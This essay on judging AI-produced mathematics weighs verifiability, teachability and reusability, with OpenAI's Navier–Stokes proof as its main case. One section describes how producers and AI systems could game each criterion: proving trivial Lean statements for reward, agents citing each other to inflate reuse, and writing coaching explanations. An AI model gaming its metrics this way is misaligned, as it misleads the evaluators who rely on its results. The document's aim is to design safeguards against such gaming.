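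Whether a result can be taught depends partly on who is learning it, so there is good reason to name the learners when claiming that a result is teachable. Failure with one group, or with one way of teaching, is weak evidence that the result cannot be taught. This dependence on the learners doesn't make the criterion arbitrary, since a medicine can also help some patients and not others.

A harder objection is that some truths may have no short explanation. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The statement fits on one line and seems like it should have an elementary proof. The known proof connects elliptic curves with modular forms. Mathematicians had to build large bodies of theory about both before anyone could ask the right question about how they were related. Sanderson allows that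 a simpler proof may exist, but thinks that proving the theorem may require all of this theory.

A long explanation can still be a good one. Students with enough time can learn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they can use what they learn about elliptic curves and modular forms on other problems. An evaluator can also test a single lemma or idea instead of the whole proof. The objection is stronger for a proof that is mostly a huge calculation with no pattern that anyone can find. But if people could not find a more instructive proof either, it would be unfair to blame the AI system, so the right comparison is with the best available human explanation.

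Someone may also explain later what the first proof left unexplained. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives several examples from one year. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues announced that, with help from Claude, they had found Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. These are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Another group then analysed the structure of the new matrices. The same month, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, which Claude had produced under his direction, on a question from 1947 about the six-dimensional sphere. Another mathematician wrote a self-contained exposition, although experts were still checking the construction in November.

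These examples show that a poor first explanation can be improved, but that this takes further work by other people. Liu, who helps to build AI systems that prove theorems, thinks that people who understand a solution and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who obtain it with AI. On this view, much of the credit for a teachable result may belong to someone other than the person or company that announced it. Anyone judging whether a result can be taught should therefore state which explanation people studied and when.

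AI tutors might do some of this teaching in future because, unlike a paper, they can answer a reader's questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them. This could well teach more than a fixed list of continuations, but that possibility doesn't show that anyone has learned from the result yet. A trial would have to remove the tutor before the final test, because a player who can ask AlphaZero for the best move can solve the puzzles without having learned anything.

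## Using the three criteria together

Few results justify both a trial with learners and a wait of several years for follow-up work, so an evaluator has to choose which tests to use. An engineer who wants to use an inequality only needs to know that it is correct and when it applies. A university department that may build a research group around a new proof also needs to know whether people can learn from the proof and extend it.

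### A working order

The evaluator should start with the statement, since reading it takes little effort and many results fail at this step. In Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. A specialist with no stake in the result can compare the statement with the original claim and say whether anyone wants the answer. If nobody does, the evaluator can skip the full check.

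Correctness comes next, because a serious error would make the later tests pointless. For a formal proof, the evaluator should ask for the files, the list of axioms and the results from several independent checkers. This takes little human time, and software checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof in about a day. A written proof needs referees from the field, who may take months.

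An evaluator can test whether a result is teachable as soon as a readable explanation exists. The relevant evidence is how learners perform on new problems that someone other than the producer sets and marks. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the chess study would take about 70 attempts at final problems in each of two groups. At an hour per attempt, students would spend 140 hours on these problems, plus the time they spend studying. A talk followed by hard questions takes a few experts an afternoon, but it only shows that the speaker understands the result.

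Reuse comes last because it takes time. After a year, and again after perhaps three, the evaluator can ask specialists which works by other people use the result, then read those works to see how they use it.

The evaluator should report the three findings separately, each with its evidence, its date, the judges and the intended users. "Not yet tested" should never look the same as "tested and failed". Combining the findings into one score causes trouble, as these invented marks out of 10 show:

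| Result | Verifiability | Reusability | Teachability | Total with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous theorem with an opaque machine-checked proof | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Modest lemma, read by one referee and used in six papers | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Popular proof with a fatal error | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

With half the weight on verifiability, the opaque theorem beats the lemma that people use. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, the lemma moves ahead of the theorem once verifiability counts for less than about 45%, and nobody has a principled reason to prefer 50% to 40%. Evaluators will probably be tempted to give verifiability a high weight simply because they can measure it most precisely. Equal weights are worse, because they put the false proof first. Adding weighted scores lets popularity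 make up for being wrong, so it is safer to set a minimum for each criterion that matters to the intended user.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

By early December 2026, an evaluator could have reported the following about the proof that OpenAI announced in September:

| Criterion | Finding | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | The Lean code establishes that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it | Whether every step of the 166-page written proof is correct |
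| Teachability | James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, said that extracting any human understanding from it had so far been very difficult | Whether students who study it, or a better explanation of it, do better on new problems |
| Reusability | Anyone can cite the theorem | Whether its lemmas or methods help with other problems |

An engineer or mathematician who needs only the theorem can rely on it with considerable confidence, as long as they remember the outside force. Anyone who borrows a lemma should take the Lean version, because the paper's version is sometimes stronger than what Lean checked. A supervisor should probably not build a student's thesis on the written proof yet.

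The finding on teachability is the weakest of the three because it depends mainly on experts' first impressions. There is some evidence that the ideas in OpenAI's proof could be explained much better than they are in its paper. In August, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had made progress on a related argument with machine help, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour. This evidence is limited, since Tao is not a typical listener and the two arguments differ.

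It is too early to say much about reuse. Some methods spread quickly, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people adapted the unit-distance technique within a week to disprove another conjecture. But a 166-page proof that specialists find hard to read could easily take years to be reused, so a lack of follow-up work after three months would mean little. Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger result, announced in November, may also attract the people who would otherwise have built on OpenAI's.

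### How producers could game each criterion

These criteria are proxies too, and they will become less reliable once money or training depends on them. If a company rewards a system for every statement Lean accepts, the easiest strategy is to prove trivial ones. The system could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on, producing a million verified but useless theorems. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the statements, but then the system gets no credit for finding a good question.

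A producer can inflate reuse by splitting one lemma into many that call each other. Counting only uses by other people prevents this, but a company that runs thousands of AI agents could have some of them build on the others' results under different names, so the evaluator has to find out who paid for the follow-up work. Software that compares proofs can't yet reliably separate real reuse from inflated reuse, because trivial rewriting can cause errors.

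The obvious way to game teachability is to write fluent text that readers rate highly but learn nothing from. Testing the readers makes this harder, but a producer who can guess what kind of problem will be on the test can write an explanation that coaches readers for it. A second test some months later, with different kinds of problems, would catch much of this.

The producer may also choose the judges. DeMillo and Lipton write that expert "referees" are reportedly screening some of OpenAI's October manuscripts in advance. They object that these reviewers are hand-picked and know where the work came from and what verdict the company expects. An early expert reading can still help find mistakes, but it should not count as an independent judgment.

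### Safeguards and what they cost

If problems are new and private, a system can't have seen the answers. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers of First Proof chose unpublished lemmas for the first batch, which mathematicians had proved while working on something larger. They gave companies and the public a week to try them. But contributors have to delay publishing their work, and each problem can be used for only one test. A batch of ten problems also gives only a very rough estimate of a success rate.

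Advance registration would stop a developer from deciding afterwards which problems to count. Before starting, the developer would list the problems, the budget for each and the rule for success. The main drawback is that competitors could see from a public list where to look. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng vì sợ AI* reports that some mathematicians already share fewer unfinished ideas, for fear that a colleague will complete them with AI and publish first. An independent body could keep the list sealed until the results come out.

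A registered list is of little use unless the developer reports every attempt. Doing so takes almost no extra computing, because the company has already run the failed attempts, but it makes for worse publicity and shows rivals where the model is weak. Checking the report is harder. An outsider can confirm that each registered problem has an entry, but can't tell without the company's records whether the model had already solved the problem before it was registered.

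Rotating the judges makes it harder to learn one judge's taste or to pressure them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that First Proof planned to hire anonymous reviewers for its second batch, with money from grants and AI companies. Company money need not bias the verdicts if the companies can't choose or identify the reviewers, but it does make the project depend on firms it is testing. New judges also apply the scale less consistently, so some should mark the same solutions for comparison, which means paying for duplicate work in fields where few people are qualified.

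Delayed assessment takes no extra work at first and removes most of the effect of publicity, because a company can't easily keep other people interested in a useless lemma for three years. But a verdict that takes three years is almost useless to someone choosing a model, because the model will be obsolete by then. Delayed assessment is therefore better suited to prizes, promotions and textbooks. A buyer needs private problems and a full record of attempts.

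### Proposals to change what mathematicians reward

Safeguards make cheating harder, but people will still make solved problems their target if careers depend on them. In his August essay, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for generating proofs, especially for being first, and more for exposition, refereeing and the other work of digestion. He says referees do essential work voluntarily and largely without credit. He also wants new venues for exposition and for negative or partial results, which would give researchers some reason to report their failures.

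Tao would let journals use AI to filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. The filter would not replace human referees. This matters because authors could use AI to revise a paper until it passed, and passing would then be weaker evidence of the paper's quality. Tao would also tightly restrict AI in the training of young mathematicians, on the grounds that producing correct homework does not achieve the purpose of the training. Homework is also a proxy, and AI has made it much less reliable. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and others also want stronger oral defences, where students have to explain their work in person.

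On 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech. In his slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he uses "Math 1.0" for the period when proofs were scarce and mathematicians built their institutions around that scarcity. He calls problem solving "only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals" and argues that pursuing it blindly now does active harm. He describes Math 2.0 as a future in which AI tools sustain the mathematical community and the understanding people need to apply mathematics well.

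He gave the lecture again at UCLA a week later. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that he was particularly worried about power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design. An AI system could find a solution that is correct in a mathematical model but exploits a flaw in the model, and people who had delegated the thinking might not notice. This is the same problem as a wrong formal statement, but with more serious consequences. According to the same report, Tao wrote in *Nature* on 22 October that AI could well improve human understanding, but only if research practices and incentives change.

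It is less clear how to organise this. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares AI to cars, which clogged streets built for people and horses. He would build separate roads for machines, such as automatically generated libraries of rough proofs that people then refine. This would reduce the load on journals, but someone would still have to choose which proofs are worth refining.

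The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which Tao recommends as a starting point, makes more detailed proposals. A working group wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands in 2025 and published it in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorses it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks authors to disclose the tools and computing resources they used, take responsibility for correctness and credit the sources of their ideas. It asks professional bodies to keep peer review, and suggests they could require a person to describe the central arguments whenever automated tools produced them. It also calls for public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry.

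The Leiden Declaration covers verifiability well and supports teachability through the required descriptions, but it gives no way to measure either teaching or reuse. It also criticises companies for using particular mathematical tasks as misleading measures of how well their products reason in general. The working group admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, so companies can ignore the declaration, though universities and journals can't if their own members insist on it. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences also lists independent verification among its priorities, in a report whose announcement Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*.

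DeMillo and Lipton think Tao exaggerates how much mathematicians used to value solutions over understanding. They point to the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg became celebrated for an elementary proof of it half a century after others first proved it. This shows the profession can reward a second proof, although one famous case doesn't show what ordinary hiring committees do.

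Their own proposal is for AI companies to submit one important result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain it and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct. Tao's rule that authors must be able to give an expert-level talk is stricter, because it would decide whether a result is published. The society's meetings would be an easy place to try that rule, and a company that repeatedly presented bad work would damage its reputation.

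Paying directly for understanding is harder. The economist Robin Hanson proposed rewarding people who fill gaps in understanding, but soon withdrew the idea because such work is hard to judge. Proving an open theorem meets a definite condition, while a claim to have filled a gap requires a judge to agree that the gap existed and is now gone. Tests with learners could settle some of these cases, but they would cost too much for everyday use.

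### The case for counting

Human judgement may be too slow for any of this to work. According to Kiến Thức, AI has solved about a dozen problems in Tao's field, and he has not had time to read all the proofs. If two referees each spent 40 hours on each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release, the job would take almost 30,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work for one person, and another release could arrive the next month. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, expects the journal system to collapse if a model that works at the level of a Fields Medallist becomes available for $100 a month, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

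Judgement can also favour insiders. Specialists may find familiar methods more natural, and may dislike a result that makes years of their own work obsolete. DeMillo and Lipton answer that the profession is open to everyone and that producers must show why their results matter. Their answer addresses who can join the discussion, but not whether the judges are biased. Hiding a solution's source from the judges can reduce bias against AI, but it doesn't remove their preference for certain methods.

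A count avoids these disputes because it relies on what mathematicians agree about. Tao acknowledges in his slides that mathematicians differ over which mathematics is interesting but broadly agree on what makes a proof correct. Epoch AI designed its collection of open problems around this advantage. An appeal for problems on 3Blue1Brown, the mathematics video site, calls evaluating AI solutions to unsolved problems a major logistical challenge and asks each contributor for a program that checks answers automatically. The work of writing that program usually determines the contributor's pay, so much of the cost comes before the test.

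This is a good argument for counts from a fixed list with automatic checking. It doesn't apply to totals that companies announce after choosing what to include, as the disputes over 722 manuscripts and 372 families showed. A department also can't judge from a count alone, even a sound one, whether its students should study the proofs.

Because judges are scarce, an evaluator can count every verified solution but have experts examine only 20 chosen at random. At 80 hours each, this would take 1,600 hours instead of 30,000. If other people had reused five of the 20 after a few years, the share reused in the whole collection would probably be between about 9% and 49%. That range is narrow enough to show that the collection was useful to other researchers, but too wide to rank it against another that did about as well.
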